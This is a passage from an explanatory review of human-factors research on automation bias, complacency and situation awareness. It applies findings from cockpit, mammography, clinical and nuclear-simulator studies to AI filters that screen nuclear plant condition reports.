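Woods and Sarter also describe "going sour" accidents, in which people and automation together turn a minor, recoverable problem into a serious one through a series of small misjudgments. Reviewers typically ask afterward why nobody put the facts together when all the necessary data was available. They will almost certainly ask this at a plant with a corrective action program, because the program keeps every report. Hindsight makes the connection look easier than it was. These accidents are also rare, partly because experienced people usually stop the sequence. The slow loss of experience that Bainbridge describes is therefore a concern even at a plant where the filter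 rarely makes a mistake.

People also need more information as a situation gets worse, which Woods and Sarter call the *escalation principle*. Any effort needed to use the computer then comes when they are least able to spare it. A manager who has only ever read the morning digest may have to learn during an emergency how to search the closed reports.

### Where a filter fits among the stages of automation

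Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed the standard way of classifying automation in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different extent, and the *degree of automation* depends on which stages they automate and how far. For a leaking pump, the stages might be collecting reports, working out that the leak is getting worse, choosing to take the pump out of service, and shutting it down.

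AI filters mostly belong in the first two stages, since selection is part of acquiring information, and classification and summary are part of analysing it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided acquisition tools into those that sort or highlight items but leave the raw data visible and those that pass on only certain items. McGuire's daily report, with the significant items in bold, was the first type, and software that closes reports before managers see them is the second.

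The same software can belong to different stages of automation for different people. A model that assigns an owner and raises a work order automates a decision and an action for the screening committee, but for a manager who reads its output, it changes what information arrives. A plant could therefore assess its screening software carefully as an automated decision and never consider its effect on what managers know.

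Many researchers think it is safer to automate the gathering and analysis of information than to automate decisions, because people who still make the choice stay involved and can catch a mistake. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were more willing to accept a high level of automation in those first two stages, as long as it was reliable, than in risky decisions.

Managers can catch a tool's error only if they have something to compare its output with. Suppose a tool recommends leaving pump D in service and attaches the worker's report. A manager who reads about oil coming from a bearing housing may reject the advice. If the tool closes the report instead, the manager hasn't handed any decision to the software, but doesn't know there was one to make. The filter has removed the evidence that would have revealed its error. A decision aid with all the evidence attached could therefore be safer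 than a filter that makes no recommendations.

Billings distinguished three kinds of awareness in a commentary in Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). *Ideal* awareness matches the real situation perfectly. *Attainable* awareness is the best a perfect observer could manage with the information available. *Actual* awareness is what people have. Better training or presentation can help when actual awareness falls short of attainable awareness. But if attainable awareness is itself too low, the person lacks the information in any useful form, and trying harder won't fix it.

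On this account, selection lowers the awareness a manager can attain, whereas a misleading label lowers only their actual awareness, because the full report is still a click away. Vendors could answer that managers can still look up closed reports in the database, but a report that nobody has a reason to look for among 10,000 others is hardly available in practice. A stronger answer is that managers who tour the plant and talk to engineers have other sources of information.

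Even an accurate filter can leave out what a manager needs if it was built for one purpose. Endsley distinguishes *local* awareness, which serves one goal, from *global* awareness, which lets people see how their goals fit together and when to switch between them. In her example, the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, the flight computer's display showed the route clearly from above but didn't show the terrain's height. The pilots worked on correcting their sideways error while they kept descending towards the mountains. Similarly, a filter that is good at finding safety-significant reports may still hide that one maintenance crew is falling behind on everything else.

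### What AI adds to the older theories

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that the problems Bainbridge identified persist with AI, which adds five more. Several of these problems stem from what Endsley calls the *automation conundrum*: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its human overseers are to know critical information and be able to take over.

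"Ironies of Artificial Intelligence" (Endsley, 2023) describes five ironies. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, was based partly on the chatbots of early 2023 and is now badly out of date. The other four don't depend on AI performing poorly. The automation conundrum, that people become less aware of critical information as automation becomes more reliable, implies that some of them get worse as AI improves.

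Systems that learn from data are hard to understand and may change. A manager who has found that the filter handles electrical reports badly might keep double-checking them after an update has fixed that problem and created another elsewhere.

People are also bad at judging their own awareness. Endsley cites her own meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found a very poor correlation between how aware people were and how aware they thought they were. People who know they are poorly informed normally act cautiously and look for more information. If the finding holds for managers, a filter could leave them less informed without their noticing, and a survey asking whether they feel well informed would do little to detect the problem. Endsley adds that automation can make awareness more variable rather than simply lower. Drivers with an autopilot have more time to look around, and sometimes do. Managers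 with fewer reports to read could likewise use the time to look at other information.

The AI may also have biases that neither its developers nor its users know about. People tend to start from the AI's answer and then look for evidence of whether it is right, which favours evidence that agrees with it. A second reader who sees the AI's label first is therefore a weaker check than one who sees only the report.

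A fluent summary can hide details that readers use to judge information, such as its source, its age and whether it conflicts with other information. It can also remove a writer's doubt. A worker's note that reads "oil on the floor, maybe from the cover?" may become "oil leak from bearing housing cover". Citations like those NIVA provides show the source, but only to readers who open them.

Havtil, Norway's petroleum safety regulator, presented the five problems in *Five AI paradoxes*. This shows that a regulator in the process industries takes them seriously, but it isn't evidence that they occur among plant managers.

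### Do these concepts explain anything?

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel criticised much of this vocabulary in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004). They argued that terms like "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" relabel behaviour without explaining it. Suppose an investigator says a manager missed a leak because of complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed leak, the explanation is circular. No finding could prove it wrong, because every missed problem confirms it. They also objected that researchers stretch such terms to situations far from the ones they first studied. Applying cockpit research to managers who read condition reports is open to this objection.

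In 1995, Billings described situation awareness as an abstraction that nobody could measure, and he warned against using it to explain errors. He still found the concept useful because it made designers think about what an operator has to know.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to the critics in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) by pointing to a large body of experiments that measure situation awareness separately from performance. A researcher can stop a simulation, hide the displays and ask participants what is happening. Awareness differs from performance because people can answer well and then choose badly, or know little and succeed by luck. Researchers can test the concept by checking whether the answers predict who notices a failure. They can also measure complacency by comparing how often people open the raw data with how often they should.

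The reply works well where researchers have taken such measurements, but not where an investigator infers complacency from a bad outcome, which is where the objection is strongest. Nobody seems to have taken the measurements for managers with AI filters, so the claim that these managers have "lost situation awareness" is still a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by asking managers, without warning, which systems had repeat defects that month and comparing their answers with the plant's records.

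Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) have since widened their criticism in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, saying that the whole field treats people as unreliable machine parts. They criticise the *substitution principle*, the assumption that a new tool can take over a job with only the intended effects. Such a swap works only if the parts of the system don't interact. But a screening committee interacts with the rest of the plant because its members carry what they read into other meetings.

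Hollnagel and Dekker also regard variation in how people work as an asset, while EPRI treats variation among screeners as a weakness that software can remove. Some of that variation may come from an electrician and a chemist noticing different things. A plant can want consistent severity grades and still benefit from readers with different expertise, as long as it doesn't assume that a model that grades consistently also provides that benefit.

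The wider dispute continues. De Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, complain that the field is losing credibility and that its terminology is internally inconsistent. A response, *As some things fade, others amplify* (2026), accepts that the field is less relevant than it should be, but calls such self-criticism healthy.

### Awareness spread across people and tools

The theories above all concern what one person knows, while a rival approach looks at the knowledge held jointly by a group of people and their tools. Edwin Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995) describes how airline pilots look up the correct speeds for a landing and mark them on the airspeed dial with small movable pointers. During the approach, they compare the needle with the pointers and don't have to remember the numbers. An account of the pilots' memories alone would leave out much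 of how the crew keeps track of the plane's speed.

Neville Stanton and colleagues developed a theory of *distributed situation awareness* in 2006. In their view, different people and devices in a system hold different information, and they don't all need the same information. The system's awareness depends on whether information reaches whoever needs it in time. One member of the system can also make up for another's poor awareness.

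A serious objection to the worry about managers is that no plant manager ever knew about every small leak. If the engineer responsible for the cooling water system knows that three pumps have leaked, and tells the manager when it matters, the manager's ignorance does little harm. A database that groups the three reports might even link leaks that nobody at the plant had connected.

Endsley, in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), objected that devices store information but aren't aware of anything. Someone still has to understand what the three leaks mean. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "awareness", but people and software also differ in practice. An engineer worried about a pump can raise it at a meeting about something else, while software passes on only what its designers and users have set it up to pass on.

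The distributed view also includes a risk that is absent from the individual theories. People can fill gaps in each other's knowledge only if they don't all have the same gap. Before automation, a supervisor, several committee members and a manager might each have read the report on the leaking pump. If they all now rely on one model's output, a single error can leave them all uninformed. On this view, how many people still read the small reports matters more than whether the manager does.

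Some decisions depend on what one person knows. A shift manager, for example, may have to judge a safety pump's condition in the middle of the night. An engineer who knows about the pump's earlier leaks can help only if the shift manager has a reason to call.

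## Controlled experiments on people who rely on automated aids

Researchers can give people the same problem with and without an automated aid and count what they miss. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem this way in 1995. Their participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends a choice from stored rules. Some participants kept more control over the decision than others. When the expert system failed, they had to decide alone. Low situation awareness went together with slow decisions after the failure, and the loss of awareness depended largely on how much control participants had kept. They could still report the basic facts but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information.

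Slow decisions matter to a shift manager at night. A management review group can usually take another day, so the poorer understanding is the more worrying result for its members.

Four years later, Endsley and Kaber found nearly the opposite in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people ran a simulated control task in which a computer could take over different parts of the work, such as generating options, choosing one or carrying it out. Awareness was higher and workload lower when the computer did the choosing. People recovered worst from a failure when they had stopped carrying out the actions themselves. Handing over a judgment therefore doesn't always reduce awareness. Participants may have used the spare effort to take in more of the situation, as a plant would want its managers to do with the time they save.

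People can also check an aid less when its reliability is constant. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed either high or low for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching what it missed than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very well with either system.

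This result applies to managers better than most cockpit research does, because the effect appeared only when people had other tasks to do, as managers do. A screening committee that meets only to read reports is probably less prone to the effect than a manager who reads the morning digest between phone calls.

### Gains and losses from the same aid

Much of the research on omission and commission errors comes from the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students, apparently the one she published with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999. Each student flew eight simulated trials of just over eight minutes on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an automated monitor that announced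 these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the monitor could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

Over 100 events, the monitor failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. The average results per student were:

| Events | With monitor | Without monitor |
|---|---|---|
| 6 the monitor did not announce | 2.44 missed | 0.18 missed |
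| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.92 followed | no instruction to follow |
| 88 others | 83.03 correct | 71.85 correct |
| All 100 | 88.67 correct | 83.68 correct |

Students with the monitor missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, while those without it missed 3 percent. (The report's discussion gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65 percent, but its averages imply 59 percent.) Almost a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

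The students did this even though they didn't think the monitor was perfect. On average, they believed it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Managers who acknowledge that their software makes mistakes may therefore be no safer than those who don't.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) said the results should set off "alarm bells" about cockpit design. But the students who had the monitor got five more events right overall than those who didn't. They got about 11 more right on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the 12 where the monitor failed. If the events where it failed mattered more than 1.8 times as much as the ordinary ones, the students would have been better off without it.

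A plant would have to make the same calculation for its AI filter. The plant gains if the filter's errors mostly concern cracked sidewalks, but even a very accurate model could leave it worse off if the errors concern safety pumps described in unusual words.

### Does more automation reduce awareness?

Single experiments disagreed, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The original papers rarely reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by score, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A value of +1 means more automation always went with a higher score, −1 means it always went with a lower score, and 0 means no relation.

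As automation increased, routine performance improved (+0.51), but situation awareness got worse (−0.29). Performance also got worse when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand again (−0.34).

The result for awareness is the weakest of the three. Of the 11 experiments that measured it, five found less awareness with more automation, four found no difference and two found more awareness. The average effect was barely statistically significant, on a one-sided test. The team measured lost awareness both by omission and commission errors and by direct questions about what people knew. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies here, because some of the evidence for lost awareness is the mistakes that lost awareness is supposed to explain.

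The most relevant finding for AI filters is that people performed worse after a breakdown when automation extended from analysing information to choosing an action (a correlation of −0.90). This suggests that a tool that sorts and labels reports is safer than one that recommends what to do about them. However, only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, and members of the same team ran both.

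"Breakdown" also meant the automation stopped completely and people had to take over. An AI filter is more likely to fail by leaving out one report and otherwise working as usual. Nobody has to take over, and the manager has no reason to think anything has changed. The −0.90 is therefore better evidence of what would happen if a plant's screening software crashed than of what happens when the software misses a leaking pump.

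### Cues that draw attention from something more important

A manager's digest can be entirely correct and still do harm if it lists five items that deserve attention but leaves out a sixth, more important one that appears only in the full list of reports. The closest laboratory equivalent is research on helmet displays for soldiers. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight civilians and eight military participants search for tanks, soldiers and land mines in images of hilly terrain that surrounded them in a virtual reality room. For half the targets, an arrow in the display pointed the way and turned into a frame once the target came into view. These cues made the targets easier to find.

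Some scenes also contained a nuclear device, which participants had little reason to expect, though they had been told that reporting it took precedence over the other targets. They were still better at finding the targets they expected, whatever their priority, and a cue to an ordinary target drew their attention away from the device. The researchers call this *cognitive tunnelling*.

The device was visible in the scene, and participants knew how important it was. A plant could likewise tell its managers that any doubt about a safety pump matters more than anything in the digest. The managers would all agree, but they might still read the five listed items carefully and skim past the line about oil from a bearing housing.

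People missed fewer unexpected targets when the cue stayed aligned with the target's place in the terrain than when it stayed in the centre of their view. In a second experiment, a handheld display reduced the problem further. These results are hard to turn into advice for a morning report. The first might favour flags inside the full list, like the bold type at McGuire, but the second might favour a separate digest, because the handheld display was separate from the scene.

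Participants in these experiments searched one scene at a time, while a plant manager can return to the list later or hear about the pump from someone else, which should make tunnelling less harmful. However, a list of 27 reports is much easier to skip than a landscape that fills most of the field of view, and the manager may never open it.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast screening resembles the work of a screening committee more closely. Trained readers search many mammograms (breast X-rays), most of them normal, for the few that show signs of cancer. *Computer-aided detection* (CAD) software marks areas that might be abnormal, and the reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests.

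In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammography cases with and without R2 ImageChecker, a computer-aided detection (CAD) program. The program missed about 16 of the 60 cancers in the set, too few to study how readers behave when the software misses something. For *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a harder set of 60 cases. It included 30 cancers, of which the program had missed 20, although the paper's abstract gives the share missed as half. The program had placed no marks on some of those 20 cases and had marked only the wrong places on others.

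Twenty readers from the earlier trial judged the new set with the program's output. The researchers wanted the readers to treat this set like the earlier ones, so they matched the number of cases and other features and tried to hide how much worse the program was performing.

On average, the readers recalled 52 percent of the cancers, or just under 16 of the 30. If they recalled all ten that the program marked correctly, they recalled fewer than six of the other 20.

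The researchers had not expected such a low figure. The software might have misled the readers, or the cancers might have been very hard to see, so the researchers showed the same cases, without computer output, to 19 other readers. This group found significantly more of the cancers, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. The difference was largest for the cancers that the program had failed to mark correctly.

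The researchers recruited the second group after seeing the first results, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random, which weakens the comparison. The most obvious difference between the groups should have made the finding less likely, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, the most highly qualified type of reader, compared with six of the 19 without it. But experience with the program could have contributed to the finding, because everyone in the first group had used it in the earlier trial and only 11 of the second group had taken part in that trial.

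Readers were instructed to examine the films in the usual way before looking at the computer's marks. Either some skipped this step, or they examined the films and then dismissed a suspicious area because the computer hadn't marked it. If people skip the reading, a plant could require committee members to read each report before they see its label, but that rule wouldn't be enough if people change their minds after seeing the label.

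The experiment also shows the risk of a tool getting worse unnoticed. The readers had learned how much to rely on the program when it missed roughly a quarter of cancers, but then it missed two-thirds. A committee could face the same risk if its screening model got worse after a department changed how it writes reports.

Even so, the readers had the films in front of them and their only job was to look at them, advantages that a manager may lack. This makes the experiment a good analogue of classification. A manager whose software closes the report is worse off than Alberdi's readers, because they could still have spotted the cancer themselves.

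### Good and bad advice to doctors

Medical researchers have since measured how much good and bad AI advice affects people's performance. In one of the larger experiments, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 US states to diagnose written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with a prediction from an AI model. According to Stein's review of automation bias, accurate AI raised the clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points compared with working alone, while systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points.

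Explaining the biased AI's predictions improved accuracy only slightly. The improvement was not statistically significant, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. This should concern plants that count on managers to spot a bad label because the software shows its reasons.

If good advice adds 2.9 points and bad advice takes away 11.3, the advice does more harm than good overall once roughly one case in five gets bad advice. With the more favourable figures of 4.4 and 9.1, the threshold is roughly one in three. Most commercial tools would give bad advice less often than that. But as with Skitka's students, this calculation counts all errors equally, and a tool with a good average could still be wrong nearly every time in one kind of case.

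In another experiment that Stein cites, researchers made a program for reading heart tracings give wrong answers, and trainee doctors' accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent. Across several studies of decision aids, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 percent of cases after seeing the aid's advice. Expertise reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

All of these programs are now old, and most gave a short answer or a mark on an image, whereas language models write paragraphs and often give better advice. In a randomised trial published in 2025, also in Stein's review, doctors used GPT-4 to help assess patients with chest pain. Their accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 percent for another, with no sign of added demographic bias.

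Those are much larger gains than accurate AI produced in the 2023 experiment. They show that doctors can make good use of a language model whose advice is mostly sound, but not how many would have noticed if it had been wrong. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and newer models should make fewer errors. That would help in most cases, but it would also give doctors and plant managers less practice at catching the remaining errors.

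The medical results may understate the effect of a bad summary, because a doctor with a written case has all the information needed to disagree with the model, while a manager who reads only a summary does not.

### AI triage with real patients

The strongest evidence in favour of AI filtering comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Unlike the laboratory experiments, it could measure what happened to patients. The trial assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In the first, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is normal practice in much of Europe. In the second, AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, and two read those with the highest scores, using the AI's marks as an aid.

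AI triage cut the number of readings by about 44 percent. The radiologists also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 in the other group. Some cancers would never have caused harm, so the number of *interval cancers* is a better test than the number found at screening. Doctors diagnose interval cancers between screening rounds, and they include those that screening missed. The final results, published in early 2026, were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference is too small to prove that AI triage was better, but the trial met its goal of showing that it was no worse.

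MASAI is consistent with Alberdi's experiment. Some radiologists may still have missed cancers because the AI gave a low score, even though the group gained more than it lost overall, as Skitka's students did. The trial shows that the benefits can outweigh the harms with a modern tool, experienced readers and a realistic mix of cases. This is evidence against the claim that filtering must make people worse at their jobs.

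But in MASAI at least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI decided only whether a second would too. Utility G's software let some reports bypass the committee. MASAI is therefore much weaker evidence for having nobody read the routine reports than for having fewer people read them.

Unlike condition reports, mammograms can also be judged separately, because one woman's mammogram reveals almost nothing about the next woman's. Three reports of leaking pumps that mean little individually may be important together. A trial that counts correctly classified cases, however large, can't detect the loss of knowledge about how reports relate to each other.

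The Swedish researchers could also find out what their system had missed, because an undetected cancer usually produces symptoms and a diagnosis. A plant has no comparable record of reports that deserved attention and didn't get it. Some of the defects described in those reports will cause a failure that someone traces back to the report, perhaps years later. Others will go unnoticed because the plant replaces the equipment for another reason first.

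### From an hour in the laboratory to a year of reports

The students in Skitka's experiment encountered a failure of their automated monitor about every five and a half minutes. The hypothetical screening model described earlier missed 12 significant reports out of 20,000 in a year, or one a month. Omissions made up 6 percent of all items in the experiment, 100 times the model's rate of 0.06 percent. Researchers include failures this often because, at the plant's rate, a participant would have to read about 1,700 reports to encounter one, and the experiment would need hundreds of participants or several months.

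Frequent failures in the experiments probably make people more careful than they would be at work. Students who catch the monitor in a mistake early know to watch it, while a manager may go a year without seeing one. In this respect, the experiments could underestimate complacency among managers. Sessions of an hour or two also can't show what happens as experienced people retire, which is when Bainbridge's theory predicts the most damage.

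Other features of the experiments raise the estimates. The students had no colleagues to catch their errors, no professional responsibility for the result and little to lose. Half the cases in Alberdi's set were cancers, and the software had missed most of those, whereas the radiologists in MASAI's comparison group found cancer in about one woman in 200. Such a set shows how people behave when the software fails, but it greatly exaggerates how often it fails.

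The comparison group can mislead too. Skitka's unaided students could watch all their gauges and did so very well. Few managers could read 27 reports a day as attentively, and most never tried. Their realistic alternative to an AI digest is one written by a tired committee, and these experiments didn't test that.

Asking managers how they would handle a wrong label would not reliably show what they would do. In cockpit simulations that Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert after saying they would not.

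For these reasons, the laboratory percentages are poor predictions for a plant, but the experiments are better evidence about causes. Skitka compared people on identical events, with and without the aid, so the aid caused the extra omissions, not the difficulty of the task. People made these omissions even though they knew the aid was fallible and had the right answer in view. Managers would probably make them too, but we can't tell from these experiments whether they would miss one important report a year or twenty.

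A more basic objection is that plants may be too complex for this kind of inference. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a dispute with Kaber over levels of automation, argue that simple and complex systems differ in kind and that complex ones are essentially unpredictable. They doubt that researchers can predict performance in a complex system from experimental data, and prefer to study work in complex settings and draw principles from that. If they are right, more experiments with students and gauges would be of little use for understanding how a plant's own managers perform.

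## Simulator studies with plant operators

Researchers can test Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about laboratory data by studying real operators. A *full-scope simulator* is a working copy of a nuclear plant's control room, with software that calculates how the whole plant would respond to each action. In it, crews of licensed operators can respond to simulated accidents that nobody could stage in a real plant.

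An NRC study of crew size shows how realistic these scenarios can be. Operators from the Loviisa plant in Finland faced five simulated accidents in crews of two different sizes. One accident began with a fire in the turbine hall. Then a steam generator tube broke, letting reactor water into the steam system, and a safety valve on the same generator stuck open, so that water could escape from the plant. According to Arigi and Eitrheim, smaller crews had a higher workload. In interviews afterwards, operators worried about keeping an overview of the plant while handling an accident. Simulator studies like this are expensive and usually involve few crews, and this one had eight from Loviisa.

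### Measuring what operators know

The most direct way to measure awareness is to freeze the simulation and question the operators. Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), freezes it at moments they can't predict. For the broken tube, a researcher might ask which generator's water level is rising, why it is rising, and how long it will take to overfill. These questions cover the three levels of awareness, and the researcher can check the answers against the simulator's data. But the method only measures knowledge the researcher thought to ask about, and a question about a valve may prompt the operators to check it.

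Researchers can also infer awareness from performance. Experts decide beforehand what a good crew should notice and do, then score each crew as it works. The scoring doesn't interrupt the crew, but a crew can follow a procedure correctly without understanding why it works. The method would be even less useful for managers, because a manager who has missed three leaking pumps might behave for months just like one who knows about them.

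In a less common method, the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), operators rate how important various plant readings were in the scenario. This method became central to a dispute over whether the laboratory findings apply to real plants.

### Licensed crews with automated procedures

Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In their table of those four experiments, more automation went with better routine performance once and worse routine performance once, and every other entry is zero. A zero means only that the experiment found no statistically significant difference, and small experiments often miss real differences.

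*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) analyses an experiment from 2002 at the Halden laboratory in Norway. Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator followed procedures for testing the plant's pressure relief system. They worked at four degrees of automation, from manual work to increasing help from a computerised procedure system. During the test, a valve failed to close.

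Crews' awareness scores rose with automation, contrary to the prediction from the laboratory findings that crews with more automation would know less and handle the failure worse. The effect on awareness was large but only just statistically significant (p = 0.05). Workload and handling of the failure did not change significantly.

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), slides for a talk, Jamieson and Skraaning describe this experiment and three others that they reanalysed. In a 2009 study at Halden, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. An expert observer pressed a button whenever the crew seemed to be out of the loop. The researchers combined these judgments with awareness scores, performance, video and interviews, and found 17 probable out-of-the-loop events. When experts examined these events more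 closely, they did not find the decline in performance that the theory predicts.

In another experiment, at a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient without affecting awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The participants are listed on one slide as licensed operators, but described on another as mostly engineers, working alone, who didn't have to use the computerised procedures. Judging from the statistics, there were probably only about six of them.

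The fourth study, from 1998, raised the more basic problem of how to measure automation. Two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting automatic devices and timing how long each was active, but different formulas could produce almost any ranking. AI filters in plants could be just as hard to rank. A filter that closes 20 percent of reports and one that labels all of them automate different things, and there is no obvious scale for deciding which is more automated.

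### Which failure, and which kind of awareness?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their meta-analysis in a 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The lumberjack effect is their name for the trade-off in the meta-analysis, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. They conceded that they had few studies of real operators in complex settings, but argued that the Halden experiment couldn't settle the matter either.

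Their most important objection is that at Halden a valve failed while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. A good procedure system might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, so the result doesn't contradict the theory.

Jamieson and Skraaning classified this performance result differently in two publications. In a 2018 table, they listed it under routine work and left the failure column empty. In their 2019 paper, they treated it as performance during a failure and wrote that the study had not measured routine performance.

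If a pump leaks and the AI filter reports it correctly, the plant manager is in the same position as the Halden crews, so the experiment gives some reassurance about that case. It provides no evidence about cases where the tool itself fails, such as when the filter closes the report of the leak.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised the awareness measure, because a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They added that importance ratings partly reflect the general knowledge of the plant that operators bring to the simulator. This second point is weaker. The same crews worked at every degree of automation, so their general knowledge could blur the differences between conditions but can't easily explain why scores rose with automation. More likely, the automated procedures drew attention to the important readings. The crews would then have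 learned something useful, though less than "higher situation awareness" implies.

The equivalent for a manager would be knowing that repeated leaks on safety pumps are serious without knowing that there have been three. Most managers could pass a test of that general knowledge, whatever their filter had left out.

Another objection was that the study had only eight crews. If more automation really makes three out of four crews slower to handle a fault, the most likely result with eight crews is that six are slower and two are faster. Eight coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 29 percent of the time, so the researchers couldn't rule out chance. A real analysis also uses the length of each delay, which helps somewhat, but a study of eight crews could still easily miss a moderate effect. The small sample is a less convincing explanation for the rise in awareness, which the study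 did detect, although a borderline result from eight crews needs repeating.

Finally, the operators' own ratings supported the lumberjack effect, because they reported more out-of-the-loop difficulties with more automation. Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. But Endsley's meta-analysis found that people judge their own awareness badly, so the ratings are weak evidence for either side.

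In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and kept their conclusion that designers have little evidence for the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues regard the question as open. Both sides agree that there are too few realistic studies and disagree mainly about what to assume until there are more. A plant deciding whether to let software close condition reports must also choose what to assume. Treating the Halden result as permission would be imprudent, because the experiment didn't include a tool that withheld information.

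### Students who followed the computer's screen

A Chinese experiment with similar technology found the loss of awareness that the Halden work did not. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance*, had 20 people deal with a simulated steam generator tube rupture. They were nuclear engineering students aged 20 to 27 with no experience of running a plant, though the paper often calls them operators. Each had three hours of training, practised at least three times and then worked alone.

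The students used three versions of the emergency procedures, in random order. One was on paper, another showed the same pages on a screen with links between them, and the third also displayed the readings and equipment relevant to each step. At a random moment in each run, the experimenters froze the simulation for three minutes and asked questions about all three levels of awareness.

Students performed best with the third version and found it the least demanding, but they knew less about the plant. Their scores were about 17 percentage points lower than with paper, if the scores are shares of correct answers, as the study's description suggests. They did worse on basic facts and on predicting what would happen next, but about equally well on what the facts meant. The researchers suggest that the students' training had already given them that understanding. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had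 instead found that people kept the basic facts but lost some of the understanding.

The third version is closer to an AI filter than most control-room automation because it selected information for the students and left the decisions to them. It did not hide any information, but Qing and colleagues think the students concentrated on the screen with the procedure and neglected the simulator's other three screens.

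The students' lower awareness didn't hurt their performance, probably because the procedure fitted the accident. The experiment didn't test a procedure that displayed the wrong readings.

Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation*, also tested novice students working alone. Most measures had data from 30 to 44 students. They compared *management by consent*, in which the automation acts when the person tells it to, with *management by exception*, in which it continues on its own except in specified situations. Utility D's "grade by exception" appears to follow management by exception.

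The students felt more rushed under management by exception, rating time pressure at 28 out of 100 compared with 19 under consent. Their overall workload did not differ significantly. They also responded about a fifth faster to a second task, so they may have had more attention to spare. The study measured workload and trust but not awareness, so it can't show whether they used any spare attention to follow the plant.

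### Expertise, teamwork and displays

Qing's students and the Halden crews differed in so many ways that it is hard to say why their results differed. Expertise is an obvious possible explanation, because an experienced operator has a good idea of what should happen next and may notice when a reading doesn't fit, even while a computer handles the procedure. However, the participants in the EDF experiment were apparently mostly engineers, and they didn't lose awareness either. Parasuraman and Manzey's review also found complacency among experts. Together, these findings make it doubtful that expertise is the whole explanation, but they don't rule it out as a factor, especially as the EDF study was so small.

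Novices may be adequate substitutes for operators on some questions. The NRC ran three large experiments with novices, then tested formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator and judged that the results further validated the earlier findings. That programme dealt mainly with workload and performance, so it offers less support for using novices to measure what an operator would know.

Teamwork could also have protected the Halden crews, since one operator can notice what another has missed. To test this, researchers would have to give the same automation to individuals and to crews. Schreck and colleagues compared their students with three-person crews of novices from an earlier NRC experiment. The individuals reported a lower workload, but they had automation and the crews had none, so the comparison can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of working alone.

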